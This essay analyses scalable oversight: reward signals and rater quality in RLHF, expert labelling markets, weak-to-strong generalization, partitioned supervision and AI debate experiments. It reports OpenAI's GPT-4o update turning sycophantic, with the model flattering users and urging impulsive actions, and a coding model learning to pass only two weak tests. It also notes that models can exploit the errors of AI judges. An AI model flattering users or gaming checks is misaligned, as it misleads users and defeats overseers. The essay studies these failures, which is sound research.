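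OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the April update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI trains on several reward signals, weighted differently, for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

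Users who tried the GPT‑4o update before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

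Better judges were therefore available in the same building, and their doubts were justified, but those doubts changed neither the reward nor the decision to release. I know of no clearer example of premise 4. Premise 2 fits the case less well, because users may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it. If so, they could tell the difference and still rewarded the wrong answer.

It's also weak evidence about how much the clicks contributed, because OpenAI gave no figures, described its explanation as an early assessment, and blamed a combination of changes.

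### Whether it matters what experts could do

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of premise 4. It used a task that models do much better than people, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators got 60% right on test examples and 53.8% on the examples meant for teaching the model. The model reached 80% when given correct labels, but it failed to make full use of the same ability when given the annotators' labels. A specialist in writing style might have produced better labels, but the model's performance depended on the labels it was actually given.

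Crowd labels also limited a model's performance on the ordinary task of choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. This may be partly because each training example had only one person's label, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people.

A more careful premise is that the oversight gap opens when the model can produce wrong answers that this overseer would approve in the time available. The original wording, that the gap opens when models "pass" the overseer, needs correcting because the gap doesn't depend only on who is better at the task, as the timetable and the contracts report showed. The second half of the premise, "whatever experts could do", needs no change.

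### Guidelines, audits and better raters

Developers give raters instructions, test them and check their work, which should make raters better at telling correct answers from merely convincing ones. This is an objection to premise 2.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares several well-known projects, which gave raters different amounts of discretion. For its 2022 research, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It did not filter them by how well they agreed, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. DeepMind's raters instead checked answers against specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. Breaking a judgement into such rules probably helps, because a rater can recognise financial advice without knowing whether it is good.

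Audits help with carelessness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes one to detect bias caused by shifts in a rater's state. But an audit that looks for disagreement will miss a mistake that everybody makes. In the 2024 programming study, the evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another and only 0.49 with the truth. The evaluators would have passed a check for agreement while approving many of the same faulty programs. To catch shared mistakes, an auditor needs reliable answers from another source, and whoever supplies them is the overseer that matters.

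A developer can also replace the crowdworkers with professionals, as laboratories now do for hard subjects, at a cost. This changes the overseer but not the logic of premises 1 and 3. It makes premise 2 false for more tasks. For example, a pharmacist will rarely reward an answer that recommends taking ibuprofen with warfarin. But premise 4 also applies to professionals once they miss a model's mistakes in the time they have.

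*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, a forum post, makes the more radical proposal that developers keep models away from such tasks altogether and aim for simpler behaviour that unaided people "feel they can competently judge." If they did, premise 2 would hardly ever apply. But people's confidence is a poor guide to their competence. The crowdworkers in Bowman and colleagues' study were overconfident, and the reading model in the 2024 experiment led more people to accept wrong arguments with full confidence after training.

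### Rewards from automatic checks

Much reward now comes from programs that run tests, compare answers or verify proofs. This is an objection to premise 1, because no person approves anything in these cases. The objection succeeds for a proof in Lean or a problem with a known answer, where the overseer's weaknesses don't matter.

An automatic check works only for what it covers. Shapira and colleagues treat a biased reward in this setting as a failure of specification, meaning that somebody wrote the wrong check. The 2024 programming reward was also automatic, but a program could earn it by passing two simple tests out of an average of 34, and the model learned to pass those two. A full set of tests would have provided far better oversight, but someone has to write it and notice what it leaves out.

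Other tasks have no such check. Nobody can run a test to verify a report about 2,000 contracts, or to tell whether advice suits a frightened patient. Developers often use AI judges to evaluate this work, but those judges make their own errors, which a model can exploit.

### Whether a model can outgrow its labels

The most serious objection is that the errors need not end up in the model, even if the first two premises are true. A capable model may already be able to identify correct answers, and training on flawed labels might be enough to make it use that ability. It could then do better than the people who labelled the data. If so, premise 3 fails, and premise 4 fails with it.

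In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak model in place of the human overseer. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The strong model consistently outperformed its supervisor. On language tasks with a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the performance GPT-4 reached when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when they also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions.

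The method did particularly badly on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, where the model must predict which reply people prefer. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They also warned that their set-up might overstate how well the method works. A large model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may be very good at imitating human mistakes, but it has no special reason to be good at imitating a small model's mistakes.

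Researchers have since improved the results and found more of the conditions they depend on. *Trust Functions* (2026) claims almost no loss from weak supervision after a second network predicts which labels are right and discards the rest. That network takes the weak model's internal activity as input, which isn't available for a crowdworker. In *SwS* (2025), a model got better at mathematics by training on answers from a generally weaker teacher, but only after the researchers removed problems on which the two consistently disagreed. Those are probably the problems on which the stronger model would most need a reliable judgment.

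More labels don't always help. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and to excessive training on its labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of language models in which the strong model's advantage eventually collapsed as the number of labels grew. A developer who collects a hundred thousand crowd verdicts may therefore train the model to reproduce the crowd's mistakes more closely.

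The type of mistake matters too. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that earlier work generally assumed clean data, while real supervisors often have systematic biases, and it proposes a partial remedy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) acknowledges that a strong model could pick up errors that are easy to learn. Preferring the longer and friendlier answer is a very easy error to learn.

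The most striking result so far comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. But both models in the experiment were tiny, and the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a scorer that had the right answers. No such scorer exists for a task that nobody can judge. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

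A related objection is that training may not need the overseer's labels. In their 2025 paper on blog posts, Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a model label its own data by searching for labels that were logically consistent and that it could predict from one another. For the blog posts, this worked as well as training on correct labels. They then trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4 on a reward model built this way. On average, it matched a version trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model gave the scores, so this isn't a comparison with the truth. The method cannot find a standard that the model doesn't already have. When the researchers secretly preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

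These results suggest that premise 3 tends to hold but doesn't always. A strong model sometimes ignores its overseer's mistakes, most reliably when the mistakes are scattered and the model already understands the task well. Developers can't yet rely on this when the errors are simple and shared among people, or at full scale.

Even if weak labels go further than expected, better ones would help, and debate might supply them. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small model learned to label science questions using debates between two copies of a larger model as extra input, and the larger model then trained on those labels. The larger model recovered 76.5% of the gap, compared with 44.1% without debate, but the whole gap was only 3.4 percentage points of accuracy. The paper also reports 70% recovery on a set of human preferences, but there the weak model scored 48.8% and the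 ceiling was 50.8%, both about what guessing would give. The supervisors in these experiments were language models, so whether premise 5 holds for people remains open.

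## The argument that experts must fail before debate is needed

A developer who agrees that crowdworkers miss too much can still hire better judges, which is simpler than using debate. A pharmacist could judge the warfarin question. Cases too hard for the pharmacist could go to a clinical pharmacologist, and then to a panel of specialists. On this view, a developer needs debate only when even the best experts it can hire don't judge well enough.

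Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so this section reconstructs it from remarks by researchers who each hold part of it. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that scalable oversight techniques were "often both unnecessary and cumbersome" for the systems of the time. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, said that most judgements weren't yet too hard, so developers could pay people to make them. He said that people hired to look at replies from ChatGPT or Claude could usually tell whether a reply was good, though he expected this to stop being true. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recommends debate for hard tasks "once the models are strong enough for this to matter."

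All of them work on scalable oversight, and none concludes that debate should wait until the best experts fail. Leike was also speaking in July 2024 about models that developers have since replaced several times.

The argument has some historical support. Fairly ordinary RLHF was enough to produce a model as well behaved as GPT-4, though in 2019 it was reasonable to expect that this would require debate or something like it.

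The argument holds today only if developers can afford enough experts for training, those experts judge well, and someone's expertise covers the whole task.

### What developers already buy

Developers have largely taken the advice to hire experts. Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 as a recruitment platform, now supplies professionals who write and grade training material. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. In February 2026, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said it paid experts more than $1 million a day (Hadas Gold, CNN). By August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor had 30,000 contractors and was paying out more than $4 million a day.

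The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports that Mercor's network has grown to over 100,000 people. Mercor's annualized gross revenue passed $2 billion in June, four months after it reached $1 billion. Foody says that developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply.

Mercor has large competitors. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI, which recruited the crowdworkers for Bowman and colleagues in 2022, and $10 billion for Mercor. Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* reported an estimate by an analyst at the data company PitchBook that the whole industry was worth at least $17 billion.

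Pay rates differ more than tenfold. The first five rows of the table come from Dagens PS, which draws on Mercor's pages and advertisements. The last two come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report on recruiters' offers.

| Who does the work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| People doing simple tasks | $12–25 |
| Average AI trainer | $31 |
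| Licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance | $75–200 |
| Doctors, in Mercor's advertisements | $110–250 |
| Lawyers, in Mercor's advertisements | $60–150 |
| Specialists in condensed matter physics | $170 |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 |

Most of these are advertised rates, and people may earn less. Dagens PS also cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle in which data labellers described earning as little as €3 an hour, although a company was recruiting for such work at €26 or more. Crowdworkers are also still in use. According to PYMNTS, experts make up only 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

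The experts do more than choose between two answers. Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, told Gold that she writes questions based on cases she has seen, sometimes as a worried parent and sometimes in the jargon of an intake form. She then corrects replies that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts consult others in their field, draw up a rubric and grade with it. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how one contractor writes a request, an ideal reply and the criteria that make it ideal. Another contractor grades those criteria, and others use them to grade chatbots.

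### Whether experts are affordable

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 comparisons between two answers. A crowdworker paid the average rate spends five minutes on each, while an expert paid $150 an hour spends 30 minutes.

| | Crowdworker | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one comparison | $2.58 | $75 |
| Cost of 10,000 comparisons | About $26,000 | $750,000 |
| Cost of a million comparisons | About $2.6 million | $75 million |

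The expert costs 29 times as much, but $75 million is only about 19 days of what Mercor pays its contractors. A large developer can clearly afford a million expert judgements of this kind. (The real bill would be higher, because the supplier takes a share.)

A million half-hour judgements also take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working full time for a year. A developer could find 250 family doctors, but probably not 250 mathematicians who can referee a proof in one subfield of number theory.

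Expert judgement is cheap for short answers, but its cost rises quickly with the length of the work, and developers increasingly want models to do long work. The graders in OpenAI's GDPval test needed 109 minutes to review a typical piece of professional work, which would cost about $270 at $150 an hour. The lawyer in the earlier example needs six weeks to read all 2,000 contracts. At $400 an hour, a thorough check of one report would cost $96,000, and a thousand such checks would cost $96 million.

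Some AI safety researchers treat oversight as a quantitative problem. Sometimes a person could judge a model's output given enough time, but nobody will pay for that much time. At least for models that aren't far beyond human ability, this is more common than the case that discussions of scalable oversight often assume, where the output is too subtle for anyone to ever understand. For example, when a coding agent submits a change to a large program, a reviewer has to decide how good the change is and whether it opens a security hole. A team that spent months on it would almost certainly find the hole, but the agent submits hundreds of changes a week, so each gets perhaps 20 minutes.

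The developer then has to compare how accurate a verdict each method gives for the same price. This weakens the argument for waiting, because debate can be worthwhile even if experts could, at some price, judge accurately without it. Debate only has to produce equally accurate verdicts for less money, or better ones for the same money. Suppose that an expert who reads a debate needs ten minutes (an invented figure) instead of 30 to reach an equally reliable verdict. On a million judgements, this would save $50 million in experts' time. If the debates cost less than $50 each to run, the developer saves money overall, even though the experts could have judged without them. Whether debate saves experts this much time is an empirical question.

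The quantitative view has a limit. Some outputs may be so subtle that properly reviewing just one would use up the project's whole budget. Whether people could understand such outputs in principle then makes no practical difference.

Price alone also doesn't settle whether to use experts or crowdworkers. For the $75 that buys one expert judgement, a developer could buy 29 crowdworker judgements and take the majority. If each crowdworker is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 86% of the time, which may be better than one expert. But if a wrong answer is so convincing that each crowdworker has only a 40% chance of rejecting it, the majority rejects it only about 14% of the time, which is worse than asking a single crowdworker. Expert judgements are therefore most worth buying for answers that mislead most laypeople.

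If an agent has to wait for approval before it acts, a three-day review may be useless, however accurate it is. Training that updates the model as it goes also works worse when verdicts arrive late.

Two developments could make experts more affordable. Larger models may learn more from each judgement, so a developer might do best to buy far fewer judgements and pay far more for each. Rubrics also spread the cost of an expert over many verdicts. An expert who spends three and a half hours writing a rubric at $150 an hour costs $525. If an AI judge uses that rubric to score 1,000 attempts, the expert costs about 53 cents per verdict, which is less than a crowdworker would cost.

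However, that arrangement saves the expert's time by having an AI judge grade the 1,000 attempts, which the expert never sees. The AI judge is therefore the overseer, and the expert's knowledge reaches the model only through the criteria. If the rubric for the knee question includes "warns about bleeding" but doesn't mention kidney disease, the AI judge may reward an answer that the expert would have rejected immediately.

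### Whether experts judge well enough

The physicians who graded HealthBench replies disagreed in more than a fifth of cases, and Epoch AI had to address errors in 42% of FrontierMath. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, adds evidence from many subjects. Nearly a thousand experts contributed its roughly 2,500 questions, which are at the edge of human knowledge.

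FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using human experts and its own AI system for searching the literature. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), it reported that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of these questions, give or take about four points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting about a thousandth of a second, and theory suggests that the element isn't a gas.

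The exam's creators later ran their own reviews and estimated that experts disagreed with about 15% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement doesn't prove an error, so the true share of wrong answers could be lower, but even 15% is a lot for an answer key.

These errors are weak evidence about what experts can do at their best, because the experts didn't work under ideal conditions. Reviewers didn't have to verify an answer's reasoning in full if that would take more than five minutes. Contributors also had to write questions that leading models got wrong, which favours trick questions.

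Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share with wrong official answers, and this effect gets worse as models improve. Suppose experts write 100 questions and give five of them wrong official answers. A model that gets 90% of the questions right will fail about nine or ten of the 95 with correct official answers. It will also appear to fail nearly all of the other five, because its answers differ from the official ones. If the developer keeps only the questions the model "fails", about 14 or 15 remain, and about a third of those have wrong official answers. Filtering with a weak model that fails nearly everything would leave the share close to the original 5%.

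Developers now pay for this kind of material. According to 凤凰网, they sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that models can't yet do, so companies such as Mercor ask contractors for "stumpers", or requests that make the model fail. Unless somebody checks the stumpers carefully, the developer risks buying a set in which the experts' own mistakes are overrepresented.

Even specialists are finding it harder to write problems that AI models can't solve. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT answer them within half an hour. He may well be able to check those answers, but he can no longer predict which problems the model will fail to solve.

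Working conditions also reduce the quality of the work developers buy. 凤凰网 describes a retail expert whose time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her work and asked two chatbots how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. A second contractor turned off the timer and worked unpaid because he feared managers would drop him for being slow.

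Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a similar case, in which a communications specialist's client sharply cut the time for each task, withheld pay for work that overran and tripled the number of people on the project. These accounts come from individual contractors, most of them anonymous, so they can't show how common such treatment is. But a Mercor spokeswoman confirmed part of what they describe when she told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

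When that happens, the developer pays $100 an hour or more for another chatbot's verdict. The developer also thinks the verdict is an expert's, so it's less likely to check it. Even a specialist who doesn't cheat is more like a busy ordinary practitioner than the best available expert when working against a timer. The argument for hiring experts relies on what they could do in good conditions, which much of this market doesn't provide. A developer could fix this by paying for more time, but that raises the price again.

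Some work has no expert standard. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to write rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody told Gold that people disagree about what is funny and that the company would need experts on how humour varies from place to place. Paying for more opinions about a joke might not reduce the disagreement.

Despite these limits, even a hurried doctor is probably a much better overseer than a layperson. Hiring experts therefore narrows the oversight gap but does not close it.

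### Tasks that no single expert covers

A patient might take warfarin, have failing kidneys and be about to start chemotherapy. A cardiologist, a kidney specialist and an oncologist can each judge part of a model's advice. Hiring all three helps, but the dangerous mistake may be in how the parts combine, which each specialist assumes another has checked.

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) expect the hardest future tasks to cross so many fields that no single person can confirm an answer. But a specialist can often still rule one out. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing the correct diagnosis.

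Their method needs a multiple-choice question with K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The developer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in their field. A yes gives the developer an ordinary label, and a no gives what Yin and colleagues call a complementary label, an option known to be wrong.

Complementary labels are enough to estimate how accurate a model is. When the model is right, it never picks the option that the specialist ruled out. When it's wrong, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of these at random, so the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). Let A be the model's accuracy and b the share of complementary labels on which the model picked the ruled-out option. Then b = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1), which rearranges to

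A = 1 − (K − 1) × b.

With four options, a model that picks the ruled-out answer 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%, and calculating this estimate doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers.

The estimate is noisier than one based on ordinary labels. To make it equally precise, a developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels for each ordinary one, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about four labels with four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, and 71 with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time. The method is therefore least efficient when there are many specialties and the model is weak.

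The experiments show the same pattern. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average was only a point below the full key, but the standard deviation between runs was 12.5 points. Combining ordinary and complementary labels reduced this to 1.6 points. On a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the model had to pick one of 16 industries, complementary labels gave an estimate of 10.8% and ordinary labels gave 19.4%.

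Yin and colleagues also used the estimated accuracy to improve AI systems. A program tried many ways of combining calls to a language model and kept those that scored best on complementary labels. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on graduate-level science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. This result may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported the better one.

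Yin and colleagues used no real specialists. They generated the complementary labels from answer keys, so their simulated cardiologist was never wrong, unsure or asked about a disease on the border of two fields. Mistakes by real specialists could matter a lot. Suppose that, on four-option questions, specialists always reject wrong answers but also reject the right one 10% of the time when asked about it. If the model's errors are unrelated to theirs, a model that is right 90% of the time would appear to be right only about 82% of the time. The paper mentions existing methods for noisy and biased complementary labels but doesn't test them in this setting.

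Real tasks also rarely come with a list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest converting some open-ended problems into this form. When a large online service breaks down, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say that the fault isn't in theirs. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that other problems won't fit. It's hard to see how the advice for the patient on warfarin would, since it could be dangerous as a whole even if each specialist approved their own part.

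The method is better for measuring a model across many questions than for judging one answer. If a specialist rules out the answer the model gave, that answer is wrong and training can penalise it. If the specialist rules out a different option, the model's answer might still be wrong. This gives a developer some information, but much less than the clear approval or rejection that the argument for hiring experts relies on.

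### Waiting until experts fail

Even if affordable, competent experts covered every current task, developers would have a reason to test debate before those experts fail. Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, so a developer who first turns to debate after they fail has nothing reliable to check it against. Bowman and colleagues point out that while experts still know better, researchers can discover their own mistakes in an experiment rather than through harm in the outside world. Building confidence in a method takes repeated trials, so the trials have to begin well before anyone depends on it.

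Leike agrees that checks by better-paid and more expert people will stop working at some point, but he describes a partial substitute. Researchers can deliberately put a flaw in a model's answer. They don't need to know how good the original was, because the altered version is almost certainly worse. They can then test whether an overseer prefers the original, and train other models to plant flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible.

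His own results at OpenAI are a warning about relying on this. His team trained a model to criticise code, using programs with bugs that people had inserted. The critic became much better at finding bugs of the same kind. The team then gave it to people judging programs that contained the model's own natural mistakes, without letting them run the code. They did slightly better on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise. The researchers could discover that the critic helped less with natural mistakes than the inserted bugs had suggested only because they had test cases showing which programs worked.

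Someone who favours hiring experts can reply that all this justifies testing debate early, but not using it in every training run. Early use has drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues needed extra training steps for debate, and a second player's text takes computing power to produce and time to read. Debate could also introduce errors, because a critic rewarded for winning may talk the judge out of a correct answer.

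An invented example shows how this could happen. A model is right 80% of the time. An expert working alone approves 95% of its right answers and rejects 90% of its wrong ones, so 94% of the expert's verdicts are correct. With a persuasive critic, the expert rejects 95% of the wrong answers but also believes some false objections and approves only 85% of the right answers. The share of correct verdicts falls to 87%. When experts already judge well, debate can improve their accuracy only slightly and may reduce it.

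This reply succeeds as an argument against using debate everywhere now, but it doesn't support putting off debate until it's needed, because small tests aren't enough. A few debates in front of an expert panel show whether the panel's verdicts improve, but not which false objections the debaters would learn to use in training. Only a training run can show that, and its results are most informative while experts can still tell whether the model's answers got better.

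Such a test is affordable at current prices. A developer could train one model with debate and one without, on work that specialists can still assess, and pay experts $750,000 for 10,000 half-hour judgements of the results. That is less than a fifth of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day. Paying experts is also compatible with using debate. Buhl and colleagues are planning for systems far beyond human ability, and they still list "good human input" among debate's requirements.

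## Debate with human judges of different expertise

Debate helps a developer only if reading both sides makes the human judge's verdicts more accurate, whether the judge is a crowdworker or a specialist. Researchers have tested this mostly on people with no special training in the subject. In the early tests, the debaters had read a story that the judges had not.

### Judges who could not see the story

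In the first attempts, two experiments from 2022, short debates didn't make people more accurate on QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues used for sandwiching. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe both experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported the first success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In their main experiment, 19 people recruited at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debating team, served as both debaters and judges. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote, which the software marked as genuine. On average, a round could reveal at most 1.8% of the story.

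After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Before the penalty, a judge who believes one answer has an 80% chance of being right, and reports that, expects a score of about −0.72. At 90%, the expected score is about −0.47. A round that makes the judge that much surer raises the expected score by about 0.25, five times the 0.05 penalty. Without the penalty, a judge could have kept asking for rounds until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

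The judges were right after 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which one person argued for an answer assigned at random. Debates were also about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect the first kind of error to become rarer and the second more common as debaters and consultants become more skilled.

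The researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 played the debaters. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been too weak at both arguing and deceiving for having an opponent to make a difference.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate between AI models improved human judges' accuracy. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. They recruited and trained 30 annotators, then kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their verdicts well. The annotators spent more than a thousand hours judging answers to questions about stories they couldn't read.

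| What the judge had | People | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant assigned to one answer | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | 89% | 92.5% |

After a debate, people scored within a point of the 89% scored by readers who had the story. By the earlier formula, they recovered 28 of 29 points, or 97% of the gap. But the 89% comes from a different group of readers, and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly, so they expect the true ceiling to be higher. If it were 100%, debate would still have recovered 70% of the gap.

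It is harder to say how well withholding a story from a judge represents a lack of expertise. The "experts" in these experiments had only read a few thousand words of fiction, which any judge could have read in half an hour. When a debater quotes the line in which the captain admits that he sold the fuel, the judge understands it as well as the debater does. But a crowdworker who reads a line from a clinical trial of blood thinners may not know whether it settles the dispute.

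The reading experiments fit the lawyer with 2,000 contracts much better, since the lawyer has the training but hasn't read the text. These results support helping a hurried expert at least as well as they support helping non-experts, so it's odd that people cite them mainly for the latter.

Persuasive models may be less of a danger to a judge who hears both sides. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made verdicts less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Persuasion helped both sides in a debate, but it helped the side with the right answer more. However, the debaters could quote passages that software had checked against the story, so the judge could weigh a fluent lie against the text. Persuasion might not favour the truth in the same way when models debate something the judge can't look up.

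### Judges who could not program

A team at New York University then tried to use a real gap in skill. They showed non-programmers a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output the code would produce. AI models argued for the answers, and the judges had a search engine. High accuracy from these judges would be some evidence that human experts could supervise models that understand things no expert does.

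The team ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project. The five judges had already worked on the debates about stories. In the first pilot, which used easy problems, GPT-4-Turbo couldn't argue competently for a wrong answer. In the second, which used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, the models made too many mistakes on both sides. Claude also refused to help if it detected that it was being told to mislead anyone. The team gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program running step by step, but that side's mistakes were still obvious.

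The judges did so well in consultancy that the team considered the test invalid. If a single dishonest model can't fool a non-programmer, debate has no error to correct. The team therefore didn't count the result against debate, which seems right. But the result does show that, at least on these tasks and with these prompts, the models of the time didn't create the problem debate is meant to solve.

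The judges visited fewer than one website per session on average, even though they could have asked the models what to search for. This is a small finding, but it is relevant to crowdworkers in general because overseers won't necessarily use a tool they are given.

### Lay judges with opinions of their own

People often have opinions about scientific claims before judging them, but not about stories they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to assess factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Debate beat consultancy by 10% overall, and Rahman and colleagues report that accuracy improved by 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% for sceptics.

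Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror-image biological molecules and supercomputers that perform a billion billion calculations per second. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it supported exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. In that debate, the dishonest side argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

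The study recruited 507 participants through Prolific across five experiments and didn't allow them to look anything up. In the main experiment, 92 people chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and the change remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Another 80 people questioned a consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

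The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Its final score of 53 right answers out of 92 could easily come from guessing. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be chance too, but comparing how much each group changed favours debate more clearly.

Two more groups read the same kind of debate and answered before discussing it with others. These answers make the result more convincing.

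| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, judged alone | 92 | 41% | 58% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before talking to other people | 127 | 52% | 63% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before talking to two AI models | 105 | 50% | 54% | 18 | 14 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48% | 59% | 58 | 25 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 16 | 18 |

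Overall, the debates corrected more than twice as many people as they misled, and the final accuracy of 59% is too far above 50% to be chance. The average gain was about 10 points, smaller than the 16 points in the main experiment. People who had talked to a consultant often changed their minds, but about equally in both directions. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, the largest increase among the groups who judged alone.

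Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned something general from a debate by having 89 people read a debate on one aspect of a topic and then answer a question about another. For example, someone who learned that supersonic airliners existed from a debate about the 1970s ban should be better at judging a statement about a later crash. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, but the second figure was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction). They suggest that the benefit transfers, because this group and the main debate group ended within a point of each other. The uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result fits full transfer and no transfer about equally well.

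Pooling judges' votes helped more than having them discuss the debate. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate and sorted them after the fact into 72 groups of three. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Among people who discussed the debate with each other, accuracy went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose.

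A developer could also keep only the verdicts from judges who are very confident after the debate. When judges reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% of their verdicts were right, but using this threshold meant discarding nearly three-quarters of all verdicts. This is far from expert-level oversight, especially since the questions had only two options.

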